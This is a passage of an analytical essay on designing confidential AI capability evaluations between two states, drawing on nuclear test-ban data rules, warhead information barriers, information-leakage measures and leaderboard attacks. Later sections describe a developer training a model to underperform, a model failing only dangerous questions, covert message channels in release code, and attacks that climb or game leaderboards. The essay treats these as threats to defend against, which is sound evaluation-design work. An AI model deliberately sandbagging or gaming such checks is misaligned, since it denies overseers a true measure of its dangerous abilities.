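The *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (CTBT, 1996) bans all nuclear explosions. Its monitoring stations detect seismic waves, underwater sound, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. They send their data to the International Data Centre in Vienna. The treaty requires the centre to give all member states equal, open, convenient and timely access to all data, "both raw and processed".

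Under the *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty*, the centre also uses standard criteria to screen out detected events that look non-nuclear, such as earthquakes, and scores how well each event meets them. Member states make the final judgement on what happened. A state can also give the centre its own criteria, which the centre applies free of charge, and the output counts as that state's product.

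The treaty has not entered into force because all 44 states on a specified list must ratify it first. At the end of 2025, it had 187 signatories, and 293 of the 321 planned stations were complete and certified (*Annual Report 2025*, CTBTO, 2026). A preparatory commission runs the stations provisionally. *Commentary on National Implementation Measures for On-site Inspections* (Tabassi, Lampalzer and colleagues, 2013) explains that nobody may use the data for formal verification before the treaty enters into force. The data has therefore flowed for decades, but no state has yet had to defend itself against a formal accusation based on it.

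Sharing raw data helps outside checkers, who can repeat the analysis instead of relying on someone else's conclusion. It probably works for the CTBT because the data reveal little that a state could otherwise hide. Seismic waves cross borders, and other governments can record many of them with their own instruments.

The raw data of an AI evaluation are the 400 questions and the model's answers. If A and B sent them to every member of a treaty the size of the CTBT, B would have to replace the whole test after one quarter, and A would have shown its rivals how its model reasons about weapons. Confidentiality duties would not help much. Article II of the treaty, which the *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act* (Government of Canada, 1998) reproduces, obliges each state to treat data it receives in confidence as confidential. But with nearly 200 recipients, a single careless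 one could leak the data, and it would be hard to identify which one did.

A and B can still adopt the division between measurement and judgement. The enclave would publish a score and its margin of error, and C would decide whether the score is alarming. C could also apply its own pass mark to the published score, much as CTBT members can use their own screening criteria. But it must do so outside the enclave, for the same reason that B may not change the pass mark between rounds.

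### Stricter rules for inspections

The CTBT also provides for inspections on a state's territory if others suspect a test there. Inspectors could come across military sites and industrial secrets that have nothing to do with nuclear explosions, so their findings pass through several filters before other states see them. The treaty and Part II of its protocol, which the Government of Canada publishes with the treaty, describe the process:

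1. During the inspection, the state may cover sensitive equipment. It may limit measurements of radiation and analyses of samples to whether the relevant kinds are present or absent. It may also close off sites of up to 4 square kilometres each and 50 in total, though inspectors can still get in if they show credibly that they need to.
2. The state may examine all photographs, measurements and samples. It may keep photographs of sensitive sites unrelated to the inspection, or put photographs under joint seal on its own territory. Inspectors must return any material that turns out to be irrelevant.
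3. The Director-General shows the state a draft of the report. The state has 48 hours to comment and to point out information that, in its view, is unrelated and should not circulate. The Director-General makes the proposed changes "wherever possible" and attaches the state's comments.
4. The report goes to all member states.

The state must not use these rights to hide a violation, and if it restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance by other means.

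All of this depends on what counts as related to the inspection. Ichimasa points out in *CTBT On-Site Inspection* that an inspection can cover 1,000 square kilometres and last up to 130 days, and that the treaty can be read in different ways on which information is relevant and how to handle it. No real inspection has settled the question, because none can take place before the treaty enters into force.

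An inspection is more like an AI evaluation than the sensor network is, because both involve outsiders examining something secret that belongs to the other side. The limit on measurements works like an output schema with two values. The limit on closed sites is also useful because it keeps them to 50 square kilometres, a twentieth of the largest inspection area. A and B could similarly limit how much of its own code each side may black out and require another form of proof for the hidden part, such as the check that it calls only permitted functions.

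Holding the 48-hour review after a run would be harmful. The fixed schema would already exclude irrelevant information, so A could only use the review to delay or argue. A and B should instead hold the review before the run, using a mock result with invented numbers. Each side could then object to a field before anyone knows what it will contain.

Where a dispute allows it, repeating the test on the stored model is safer than keeping a record under joint seal. With a joint seal, the enclave could encrypt the full record of questions and answers so that only A's and B's keys together can open it, and keep it for a later dispute. The record would help if B suspected a fault in the scoring. But it would have to leave the enclave, which would break the policy's rule that everything else stays inside, and someone who stole both keys years later could read it all.

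C might also ask to watch a run. Under the CTBT, the state that requested an inspection may propose an observer. The inspected state can refuse, but the inspection report then records the refusal. A and B could give C the same right to propose an observer for the parts of the run that reveal no secrets, such as the attestation check, and publish any refusal.

### Contractors and scientists

Companies and researchers outside government can get some CTBT data. The CTBTO sets out the terms for firms that work on the network in *Procedures for Access to IMS Data and IDC Products by Contractors*, and those for scientists on the page *vDec*, named after its virtual Data Exploitation Centre:

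| | Contractors | Scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Work that the CTBTO has commissioned | A research project that the CTBTO has approved |
| Data | Only what the task requires, and no bulletins with screening of events | Only what the study requires, within set dates and regions |
| People | At most three named persons may request data | At most three authorized persons, whose nationality the CTBTO must know |
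| Passing data on | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Publication | Allowed if the CTBTO raises no objection within five working days of receiving a copy | Findings allowed, raw data forbidden |

Contractors lose access when their contract ends. If they need more data before then, the CTBTO can propose amending the contract. Scientists apply through their organization, and every participant must sign a confidentiality contract.

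The limit of three people probably makes a leak less likely and easier to trace. These terms also work because a contractor that breaks the rules can lose a continuing supply of valuable data, and because one leaked batch of seismic data does little damage. A and B could hardly offer anyone the real questions on such terms, because one leak would ruin them for all remaining rounds. But they could use similar contracts to let independent experts check material they could tolerate being leaked, such as the release code, mock questions or the technical records of the hardware.

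The five-day rule is unusual because it treats silence as approval, whereas under the IAEA's rule for summaries silence blocks release. A and B need both defaults. The quarterly result should be released without further approval, since both sides approved it before the run. A paper by one of B's scientists about how B designed its test should be released only if both governments actively agree, because otherwise a secret could get out when an official forgets to reply.

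Objections can also reveal information. If an outsider submitted ten guesses about A's model and A objected to one, the outsider would have a good idea which guess was right. When a CTBTO contractor has to delete a paragraph, the objection doesn't give away the data, because the contractor already has it. So A and B should review only papers by people who already have the information.

### Which rules need a standing agency

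Under the CTBT, a state can ask another to clear up a suspicion without going through an agency, and the other must reply within 48 hours. A and B could likewise promise to answer C's questions about procedure within 48 hours, such as whether the enclave ran the approved code. They would have to exclude questions about individual answers, because each reply would release new information.

The second rule covers disputes over the agreement itself. Under INFCIRC/153, if negotiation fails, the state and the IAEA each appoint one arbitrator, and these two elect a third. If an appointment takes longer than 30 days, either party can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to make it. Two of the three arbitrators must agree on a decision, which binds both parties. This procedure does not cover the Board's findings that it cannot verify a state's compliance. A and B could use such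 a tribunal for disputes that no program can settle, such as whether a minister's remark about the test broke the rule on public statements. The arbitrators would not need to see the test questions or the model to decide this.

Other rules only work if somebody is permanently in charge. The IAEA draws its broader conclusion by evaluating all the relevant information available to it, including signs of undeclared activities, and an enclave that runs once a quarter has no such information. The CTBT's Director-General decides which of a state's proposed deletions are possible. Somebody also has to vet contractors, read their papers within five days, and investigate alleged breaches. CTBT staff may not take instructions from any government, which matters most in an investigation, since the suspect might be an official of A or B.

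A and B could create a small joint office for these tasks, staffed mainly by citizens of other states. It could manage the contracts, answer C's procedural questions and investigate leaks without holding the model or the evaluation questions. It would be far easier to trust than an IAEA for AI, because a corrupt employee would have little to sell. But it could not search for a second, undeclared model unless A accepted inspections of its data centres, and the office would then start to collect secrets.

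## Choosing the result format: pass or fail, bands or scores

Clause 2 of the checklist requires an output schema, but A and B must still decide how much detail its fields should contain. The enclave could release a single "pass", a band such as "10 to 20 per cent", or a score for each domain. Nuclear weapons laboratories have worked on nearly the same problem since the 1980s, because an inspector must confirm that a container holds a real warhead without learning the warhead's design.

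### A green light or a red light

Treaties between the United States and Russia have limited missiles, submarines and bombers, which inspectors can count without examining a warhead. In *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, Yan and Glaser consider future treaties that limit the warheads themselves. Inspectors would then have to check individual warheads, because a state could otherwise hand over a fake for dismantling and keep the real one.

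The usual proposal is an information barrier, a device that measures an object, compares the measurements with criteria both sides agreed on earlier, and shows the inspector only whether the object passed. The United Kingdom and Norway jointly designed one and tried two prototypes in 2009 on a mock bomb that contained cobalt-60 instead of plutonium. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) explains that a green light meant the declared material was present, and a red light meant it was absent or there was too little of it. The device revealed nothing else and deleted its measurements right after showing the light.

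A later version measured real plutonium. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that this version checked whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above an agreed threshold, since the host, the state that owns the warhead, may want to keep the exact composition secret. The two countries tested samples with known ratios to estimate how often the light would be wrong. They found it harder to interpret the light when the inspector doesn't know the true ratio. A sample far above the threshold almost always passes, but one just below it may also pass by chance, and both produce the same green light. State C will have the same difficulty interpreting a pass from A's model.

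### Stated attributes or a reference object

An attribute check tests whether an object has certain declared properties. AVNG, a system that Russian scientists built with American support and demonstrated in 2009, checked whether plutonium was present, whether there was more than 2 kg of it, and whether its ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1.

A template check compares the object with a reference warhead instead, so nobody has to state what the properties should be. In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019), inspectors obtain the reference warhead by visiting a missile base unannounced and picking a weapon at random. The comparison can use very little data. Glaser, Barak and colleagues point out in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2020) that one American system needs only 16 numbers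 to confirm a warhead's identity.

Bands and pass marks share a weakness with attribute checks. Hecla and Danagoulian (2017), in *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena*, argue that attributes must be broad to protect secrets, which lets more fakes through. A threshold of 2 kg hides the warhead's exact mass, but a crude lump of plutonium would also meet it. Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2018), in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, add that the list of attributes may itself be sensitive. Yan and Glaser report that experts generally consider templates harder to cheat, but the parties must store and protect the reference data between inspections.

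"Below 20 per cent" is an attribute too. The threshold may reveal what level B considers dangerous, and very different models can meet it. For a template check, the enclave could run B's questions on A's model and on a public reference model, and release only whether A's model did better. C could try the reference model, so it would probably understand this result better than a percentage on questions it cannot read. But B can also run the public model on its own questions, so B would know the exact score that A's model had to beat, while A and C would not.

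### The 2026 design with two counts

Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, chose a format between a single pass-or-fail light and a full measurement. Their device sends pulses of neutrons through an object. Each isotope absorbs neutrons of particular energies, and a neutron's energy determines when it reaches the detector. The circuit counts neutrons in two time windows and discards the rest. Uranium-235 absorbs strongly in the window from 54 to 58 microseconds, while neither of the tested materials absorbs strongly in the window from 95 to 105 microseconds.

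The inspector reads the two counts from a row of small lights, converts them to rates and divides the first rate by the second. The ratio was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium, which stood in for a genuine warhead component, and 0.482 for depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake. The difference was about six times its standard error, so it was very unlikely to be due to chance. In a real inspection, the treaty would fix the windows, the measuring time, the statistical test and its threshold in advance.

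The second window lets the inspector detect a host who has replaced the uranium-235 with a material that absorbs neutrons of every energy. That material would lower the first count as a real warhead does, but it would lower the second count too, so the ratio between them would differ from a real warhead's. The host places a uranium foil of secret thickness in the beam so that the inspector cannot work out the warhead's composition from the two counts.

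The design is still at an early stage. The reported result excludes a day when the neutron source was unstable and raw count rates varied by more than 15 per cent. Kowitt and colleagues have not yet tested the device on fakes with the right materials in the wrong shape.

In some designs, a failed inspection reveals more than a successful one. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes detectors that the host loads beforehand with the negative of a genuine warhead's image. A genuine warhead then produces a flat picture, while a fake leaves a visible pattern. That may deter cheating, but a model that fails an AI evaluation by scoring high has not cheated. A and B therefore need a format that reveals no more when the model fails than when it passes.

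### An output schema of three digits

Suppose A and B choose bands with cuts at 10, 20 and 40 per cent of all 400 questions. The result then fits into three digits:

| Digit | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Round | 1 to 8 |
| Band | 1 (below 10 per cent), 2 (10 to below 20), 3 (20 to below 40), 4 (40 or more) or 0 (no result) |
| Quality | 1 (normal), 2 (reduced confidence) or 0 (no result) |

The result 531 would mean that in round 5 the score was at least 20 but below 40 per cent and that the run met the agreed quality standards. Everyone knows the round number in advance, so only the last two digits give new information. They have nine permitted combinations: four bands with two quality values each, and 00 for "no result". The release code prints 00 if it finds any other combination, such as 01 or 30.

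Several rules keep other information out of the result:

- Every field has a closed list of values, and none accepts free text. There are many ways to write a comment such as "the run went normally", and the choice of words could encode part of a question.
- Every field appears in every result. If a field for chemistry warnings appeared only when needed, its presence would be the warning.
- Every result has the same length. Encryption hides what a message contains but usually not how long it is.
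- Each result has exactly one encoding. Many data formats allow 20, 20.0 and 2e1 for the same number, and three named fields can stand in six different orders. Malicious release code could use these choices to send a message.
- The schema settles borderline cases. Here 80 correct answers, exactly 20 per cent, belong to band 3, and a blank answer counts as wrong.
- Every kind of failure produces 00, whether the model crashed, the power failed or the questions did not pass their checks.

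Error messages and running time are outputs too. *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) gives the example of a detector that reveals a strong radiation source by finishing quickly. Publishing at a fixed hour hides the running time from C, but the party that rents the enclave can see from its bill when the machine stopped. The enclave should therefore run until a fixed time every quarter, even if the evaluation finishes early.

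Even a result of 00, which means the run failed, can reveal something about A's model. B could include a question slightly longer than the longest text it thinks the model can handle. If the run failed, B would learn that its guess was probably right. So a problem with one question should count as a wrong answer, and only a failure of the whole run should produce 00.

### What each format reveals and what it is useful for

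Vavrek and colleagues write that a warhead inspection must accept every real warhead, raise an alarm at every fake and reveal nothing else. No result format for an AI evaluation fully meets all three requirements, so the choice depends on what A, B and C want to do with the result.

| Format | What B and C learn about the model | What A learns about the test | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
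| Pass or fail at 20 per cent | Which side of the cut it is on | Whether retraining moved the score across the cut | Whether a single rule applies, such as a ban on deployment |
| Four bands | Its rough level, and when it crosses a cut | Whether retraining moved the score across any of three cuts | Which of several graded duties applies |
| Score rounded to 5 points | Roughly how fast it is improving | Whether retraining made a fairly large difference | Whether to prepare for the next cut |
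| Exact score | Small changes as well | Whether retraining affected even a few questions | Few that a rounded score does not |
| Exact score in each domain | Where it is strong and weak | Which domain to train on next | Which domain needs safeguards |
| Exact score with confidence interval | The same as from an exact score, and possibly how consistent its answers are | The same as from an exact score | Whether two results really differ, and whether to test again |

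A rounded score is usually better than an exact one. With 400 questions, chance alone easily moves a score by 2 points, so an honest reader learns little more about the model's ability from the exact number. A cheater learns much more from it. With the trick of repeating each question a different number of times, B can learn eight answers from an exact score. A score rounded to the nearest 5 points has only 21 possible values, so B can learn at most four answers from it. B can learn two answers from a result in four bands and one from a pass or fail.

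Whether a confidence interval reveals more than the score depends on how the enclave calculates it. For a score of 20 per cent on 400 questions, the standard formula gives a 95 per cent interval from about 16 to 24 per cent. Anyone can calculate this from the score, so publishing it reveals nothing more. If the enclave instead bases the interval on repeated attempts at each question, the width of the interval reveals how consistently the model answers. A and B would have to treat that interval as a separate output.

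An overall score can hide a dangerous ability in one domain. If a model answers 64 per cent of the chemistry questions correctly and 4 per cent in each of the other three domains, its overall score is 19 per cent, which puts it in band 2. A and B could instead publish the band of whichever domain scored highest, without naming it. C would then see band 4 but not learn that chemistry was the reason.

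### How often a model lands in the wrong band

A model's true rate is the share it would answer correctly of all the questions B could have written on these subjects. B's 400 questions are only a sample, so the score will usually differ from the true rate. If p is the true rate and n the number of questions, the standard error of the score is:

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.2 × 0.8/400) = 0.02, or 2 points, for p = 0.2 and n = 400

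A model with a true rate of 18 per cent should be in band 2, but it lands in band 3 if it answers at least 80 questions correctly. If its answers are independent of each other, the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution, and the probability is:

P(X ≥ 80) = Σ C(400, k) × 0.18^k × 0.82^(400 − k), for k from 80 to 400, ≈ 0.165

That is about one time in six. If the rule for borderline cases placed exactly 80 correct answers in band 2, the probability would fall to 13.5 per cent.

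B uses the same questions in all eight rounds, so an unlucky selection would put an unchanged model in the wrong band every quarter. If B used new questions each time, the errors would vary, but the model would have a 76 per cent chance of landing in band 3 at least once in two years. A and B should therefore decide in advance whether a single result in a higher band triggers a duty.

One remedy is a neutral zone around the cut. Suppose the enclave publishes "close to 20 per cent" for any score from 18 to below 22 per cent. Another remedy is to ask 1,600 questions, which halves the standard error:

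| Test | True rate | Right band | Neutral zone | Wrong band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 questions | 18% | 83.5% | none | 16.5% |
| 400 questions | 22% | 84.7% | none | 15.3% |
| 400 questions with neutral zone | 18% | 48.0% | 49.6% | 2.4% |
| 400 questions with neutral zone | 22% | 52.0% | 45.9% | 2.1% |
| 1,600 questions | 18% | 97.9% | none | 2.1% |
| 1,600 questions | 22% | 97.6% | none | 2.4% |

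Both remedies greatly reduce the share of wrong bands, but the neutral zone leaves nearly half the results undecided. It also reveals more about the model, because "close to 20 per cent" places the score within 4 points, while the narrowest band is 10 points wide. With 1,600 questions, A avoids this extra disclosure, but B has to write 1,200 more questions and keep them secret.

A and B could combine the two. If the first 400 questions gave a score in the neutral zone, the enclave would run 1,200 reserve questions and publish only the final band. Most models would not need the reserve questions. Philippe and colleagues suggest something similar for warhead tests, which would be repeated until the error rates are as low as the parties want. The enclave would have to run for the same time in either case, because extra hours would reveal that the score was close to the cutoff.

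Results by domain are much less reliable because each domain has only 100 questions. The standard error near 20 per cent is 4 percentage points, so a model with a true rate of 18 per cent lands in band 3 or higher 34 per cent of the time. If A and B publish the band of the highest-scoring domain, and the true rate is 18 per cent in all four, they will report band 3 or higher about 81 per cent of the time. A would probably insist on more questions or a higher cut-off for this format.

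### A model tuned to stay below the cut

A could also aim for a particular band. It could submit an earlier version of the model, limit how long the model reasons, or train it to get some answers wrong. A does not have B's questions, but it can write its own practice test and adjust the model until the score is low enough.

Chance makes this somewhat harder. A model tuned to a true rate of 18 per cent still lands in band 3 one time in six. To stay below the cut about 99 times in 100, A must lower the rate to about 15.5 per cent. With 1,600 questions, 17.7 per cent is enough. A longer test is therefore fairer to an honest developer, but it lets a dishonest one tune its model closer to the cut. A needs a larger margin at either test length, because B's questions may be easier than those in A's practice test.

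An exact score would at least show C that a model stays at 15 or 16 per cent every quarter. With bands, C can't distinguish that model from one at 11 per cent. B could keep the cuts secret, but then C would not know what a band meant. A better option is to place the cut well below the level that A and B consider dangerous. If they think danger begins at 30 per cent, they can attach the first serious duty to band 3, which begins at 20. A model just under the cut would then still be some way from dangerous, unless it had deliberately underperformed.

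### Errors that a coarse result hides

The main objection to a coarse format is that a bad test can produce the same result as a safe model. If the scoring code expects a single letter and the model writes full sentences, every answer may count as wrong. Because B has never worked with A's model, its prompts may also fail to bring out what the model can do. Or the model may underperform on purpose. All three lower the score, so C might see a reassuring band 1 and have no reason to doubt it. An expert who could read the answers would probably notice the scoring error within minutes.

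Control questions with known answers can catch many of these errors. Suppose the enclave mixes in 40 unscored, ordinary science questions, drawn at random from a large pool that both sides have approved, and that a working model answers 95 per cent of such questions correctly. If the quality digit changes to 2 at seven or more mistakes, a working model triggers the change about once in 300 runs. A model whose accuracy a fault has reduced to 70 per cent triggers it in about 98 runs out of 100. The control questions should be spread over the whole test so that they also catch a fault that begins halfway through.

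The enclave can also run a public model on B's secret questions. B already knows that model's score from its own laboratory, so a clearly different score suggests a fault in the enclave or the scoring code. In a similar step described by Philippe and colleagues, inspectors choose some of the used detectors and expose them again to see if they still work.

Neither check would detect a model that answers ordinary questions well and fails only the dangerous ones. Tolk warns of the same problem in inspection equipment, where a "hidden switch" makes a device work correctly during tests and give false results in actual use. The second window of the neutron design suggests a better control. B could pair dangerous questions with harmless ones that require similar knowledge, such as how to make a medicine with the same laboratory techniques. A large gap between the scores on the two groups would change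 the quality digit. An honest developer could also cause such a gap by removing dangerous material from the training data, so a changed digit should lead to a closer look rather than an accusation.

Prompting needs a minimum standard, which A and B can also write into the policy. For example, A could supply the instructions and tools it uses for its own tests, and the model could have five attempts at each question. The quality digit would change to 2 if the run did not meet this standard, if the model left more than an agreed number of questions blank, or if the control questions went badly. One digit for all these problems reveals less than a separate flag for each.

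Publishing a band with reduced confidence is also better than replacing it with 00. Most faults lower a score, so "40 per cent or more, reduced confidence" is still a serious warning, while "below 10 per cent, reduced confidence" means very little.

A might still prefer a doubtful result to a bad one. A and B could therefore agree that after two consecutive quarters with 00 or reduced confidence, they will apply the duties of band 4 until a normal run shows otherwise. B would then have a reason to sabotage the runs, for instance by submitting questions that fail the enclave's checks. Since B's questions stay the same anyway, it is simpler to check them once, before the first round, than to exempt failures that the enclave traces to B's material. The enclave must not publish the cause of a failure. It could apply the exemption privately, by keeping a count and printing band 4 only when the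 second failure was not B's fault, but that would give band 4 a second meaning.

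## Measuring how much repeated results give away

A and B can now say what a single result contains, but they will publish eight, and each side can compare them, so they need a way to add up what the series reveals. Researchers in quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security, measure leakage by how much better an observer becomes at guessing a secret.

### Guessing the secret in one try

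An observer with a single guess will pick the value that seems most likely. Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2016), in *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow*, compare the chance that this guess is right before and after the observer sees an output. Write π(x) for the probability that the observer gives to the secret x, and P(y | x) for the probability of the output y if the secret is x. Then:

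V(before) = max over x of π(x)

V(after) = Σ over y of [max over x of π(x) P(y | x)]

min-entropy leakage = log₂(V(after) / V(before))

One bit of leakage means that the observer's chance has doubled.

Suppose State C thinks all 401 scores from 0 to 400 are equally likely, so its chance of guessing the right one is 1 in 401. If the enclave publishes which of four bands the score falls in, C can prepare one guess for each band, and it will be right whenever the score is one of those four guesses. Its chance rises to 4 in 401, and this fourfold increase means the band has leaked 2 bits.

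The same reasoning gives a limit for any output with N possible values. The observer prepares one guess for each value. Before the observer sees the output, none of these guesses is more likely to be right than the best single guess. So V(after) is at most N × V(before), and the leakage is at most log₂ N bits. This holds whatever the observer believed beforehand, even if the output is partly random. The largest leakage over all possible beliefs is the system's min-entropy capacity.

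An older measure, Shannon's mutual information, counts the average number of bits that leak. Mestel (2019), in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, recalls why security researchers moved away from it. If a system reveals a whole encryption key one time in eight and nothing otherwise, seven eighths of the key stays hidden on average. That sounds safe, but an attacker still has a one-in-eight chance of getting the whole key.

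Eight results in a row can be treated as one long result. If each has N possible values, the series has at most N⁸, so it leaks at most 8 × log₂ N bits. This limit holds even if B chooses its second test after seeing the first result. Mestel treats everything an observer might do as a single plan made at the start, such as "if the band is 2, ask these questions next, and if it is 3, ask those". Under any such plan, B can see at most N⁸ different series.

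For the formats that A and B have considered, the limits are:

| Result in each round | Possible values | Bits per round | Bits over eight rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, fail or "no result" | 3 | 1.58 | 12.7 |
| Four bands or "no result" | 5 | 2.32 | 18.6 |
| Band and quality digit | 9 | 3.17 | 25.4 |
| Score rounded to 5 points or "no result" | 22 | 4.46 | 35.7 |
| Exact score out of 400 or "no result" | 402 | 8.65 | 69.2 |
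| Four domain scores out of 100 or "no result" | about 104 million | 26.6 | 213 |

Four domain scores can therefore reveal more in one quarter than the band and quality digit in two years.

A limit of 18.6 bits means that eight results can multiply B's chance of guessing a secret of A's by up to 5⁸, or 390,625. A one-in-a-million chance could become 39 per cent. The actual leakage is often much smaller. For instance, if neither the model nor the questions change, all eight results should be the same, so the last seven add nothing.

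A and B have to worry about small, valuable secrets. No format in the table puts the weights at risk, since even a one-gigabyte file contains 8 billion bits. The answer key to 400 four-option questions contains 800 bits, so even exact scores can't reveal most of it in eight rounds.

### One bit can be the whole secret

Whether A trained its model on a stolen document is a single bit, and it may be worth more to B than everything else about the model. Kawamoto and colleagues describe a way to take such differences into account. A gain function g(w, x) states, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the observer gains from the guess w if the secret is x. An observer who needs the exact secret gains 1 for the right value and 0 for any other. One who only needs to know whether the model exceeds the chemistry limit gains 1 for any guess on the correct side. A third may be allowed several tries. The observer's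 best expected gain before the result is:

V_g(before) = max over w of Σ over x of π(x) g(w, x)

The gain after the result follows in the same way, and the logarithm of the ratio is the g-leakage.

A and B can't list every use that a rival might have for a result, but they don't need to. By what Mestel calls the "miracle" theorem, the largest possible g-leakage is at most the min-entropy capacity for every gain function. A result with five possible values can therefore multiply an observer's expected gain by at most five, whatever the observer wants. By Mestel's account, this also covers secrets that are only related to the model, such as whether A's laboratories have made a certain discovery. According to *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016), there is always some scenario that reaches this limit.

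But the theorem limits a ratio, which is a poor measure of the damage. Suppose a secret is worth a billion dollars to B, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing it. B's expected gain is a million dollars, and a result with five possible values can raise this to at most five million. If B already has a 40 per cent chance, the result might raise that to certainty. This leaks only 1.32 bits but increases B's expected gain by 600 million dollars.

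The theorem also assumes that no guess has a negative value. Suppose B is considering publicly accusing A, and would gain 1 if the accusation is true and lose 1 if it is false. At even odds, B's expected gain is 0. A one-bit result that settles the matter raises it to 0.5, because B then accuses A only when the accusation is true. A bound that multiplies the original expected gain can't account for this increase, since any multiple of 0 is 0.

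Rare results need separate attention because the measure averages over all outcomes. *Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2022) instead measures what one particular outcome reveals. If the enclave prints "fail" only for the one model in a thousand that has a certain ability, a "fail" raises C's belief in that ability from 0.1 per cent to certainty, a thousandfold increase from a one-bit result. Even the average can exceed the limit if the observer doesn't weigh gains in the ordinary way. *An Extension of the Adversarial Threat Model in Quantitative Information Flow* (2024) gives a formula by which the limit in bits doubles for a cautious observer who averages the square roots of the gains and then squares the result.

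A and B should therefore use the bit count as a ceiling, and each should also list the few facts that must not get out. For each fact, they can ask whether any permitted result could reveal it. If one could, lowering the bit count will not help, and they have to change the format or the checks on the questions.

### What A can learn by submitting different models

Machine-learning competitions have the same problem as A and B. On the platform Kaggle, participants submit answers to a test, see their score on a public leaderboard and try again. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed how a participant with no knowledge of the subject can climb such a leaderboard when the answers are yes or no:

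1. Submit many random lists of answers.
2. Keep the lists that score better than half.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of these lists give.

Each list that scores above half agrees with the answer key slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. After k submissions on n questions, the final list beats 50 per cent by an amount proportional to √(k/n). Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, raised a score on 1,000 questions from 50 to 80 per cent within 1,000 submissions. The score rises without the participant learning anything useful about the subject. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the leaderboard counted 4,000 of 12,000 answers, and the final list did no better than chance on the other 8,000.

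A doesn't see the questions, so it can't hand in a list of answers. But it could get the same effect by submitting code that computes each answer from the text of the question and a secret key. With 400 yes-or-no questions and exact scores, seven such submissions would let A raise the eighth score from 50 to about 54 per cent. A wants a low score, so it would reverse the final vote and get about 46 per cent.

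Bands make this harder, since every score near 50 per cent falls into band 4 and A learns nothing from it. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) describes a way around this type of obstacle, in which the attacker shifts its scores using questions whose answers it already knows. A could deliberately get enough of the easy questions wrong to bring its expected score to exactly 40 per cent. Each band would then show whether A's random answers had done better or worse than expected. Eight rounds are too few for this attack to achieve much, but it would become a serious problem if A and B tested every week.

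### The Ladder and the attacks on it

Blum and Hardt's remedy, an algorithm called the Ladder, compares each new score with the best one so far. If the new score is better by at least a set margin, the Ladder publishes it, rounded to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best score, so the participant can't learn from small random differences.

The proof that this works relies on counting the bits needed to describe everything the participant has seen. With a margin of 10 points, there can be only about ten improvements, however many submissions there are, and the description only has to include when they happened and how large they were. The error of the published best score is therefore at most of the order of (log k / n)^(1/3), while on an ordinary leaderboard it can grow with √(k/n). Going from a thousand to a million submissions raises the Ladder's limit by about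 a quarter, but can multiply the ordinary leaderboard's error by about 32.

Mestel proved more generally that the information leaked by a system with finite memory and no randomness grows either in proportion to its running time or only with the logarithm of that time. Mestel considers logarithmic growth safe. A and B could move from proportional to logarithmic growth by publishing the highest band that the model has reached so far. Leaving failed runs aside, four bands allow 65,536 different series over eight rounds, or 16 bits. If the published band can only rise, 165 series remain, or 7.4 bits. However, the published band would not fall when A made the model safer, so A would have less reason to do so.

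Blum and Hardt also ran the Ladder on 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on predicting the quality of photos. The resulting ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's, with no statistically significant differences. However, the competition's original leaderboard had little overfitting (tuning to the particular test instead of the subject), so the experiment shows only that the Ladder does little harm to honest participants. The evidence that it stops dishonest ones comes from the proof and the simulation.

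A year later, *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions* (Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues, 2016) described an attack that defeats the Ladder in competitions where participants predict a number from many measured features. The attacker submits one model for each feature and notes which one caused the last jump in the published score. The attacker keeps that feature, tries adding each of the others to it, and repeats the process. In a simulation with 120 samples, about a third of which counted for the leaderboard, and 1,000 features unrelated to the answer, ten rounds brought the published error down to about 0.4. The true error was close to 1, the same as from always guessing the average. The attack works mainly because the sample is small, and it needs nearly 10,000 submissions. To repair the Ladder, Chaibub Neto and colleagues publish an average over random resamples of the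 test data instead of the actual score.

Zheng found two more weaknesses. A version of the Ladder that chooses its own margin fails against a simple attack in which the participant swaps two answers at a time. A participant with many accounts can also remove the protection by starting afresh with each one. This second weakness matters if B also wants to use its questions on other states' models, because A and any states that share their results with it count as a single observer.

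By Zheng's rule of thumb, reliable scores to the nearest 10 points take about 1,000 questions, and scores to the nearest point take a million. A test of 400 questions therefore supports reliable scores only in steps of about 14 points, which is wider than the band from 10 to 20 per cent.

### Private benchmarks for language models

The ARC Prize is a competition built on visual puzzles that are easy for people. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) estimates that from 2020 to 2024 its organizers disclosed 10,000 scores on the same 100 private puzzles. If each score had 101 possible values, the limit on leakage would be more than 66,000 bits, which is too high to offer any protection. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) proposed using separate sets of puzzles for intermediate and final scores. The newer version of the competition does this, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), with 120 "semi-private" puzzles for the running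 leaderboard and 120 private ones for the final ranking. The organizers describe the risk of leakage but don't measure how much the 10,000 scores distorted the results.

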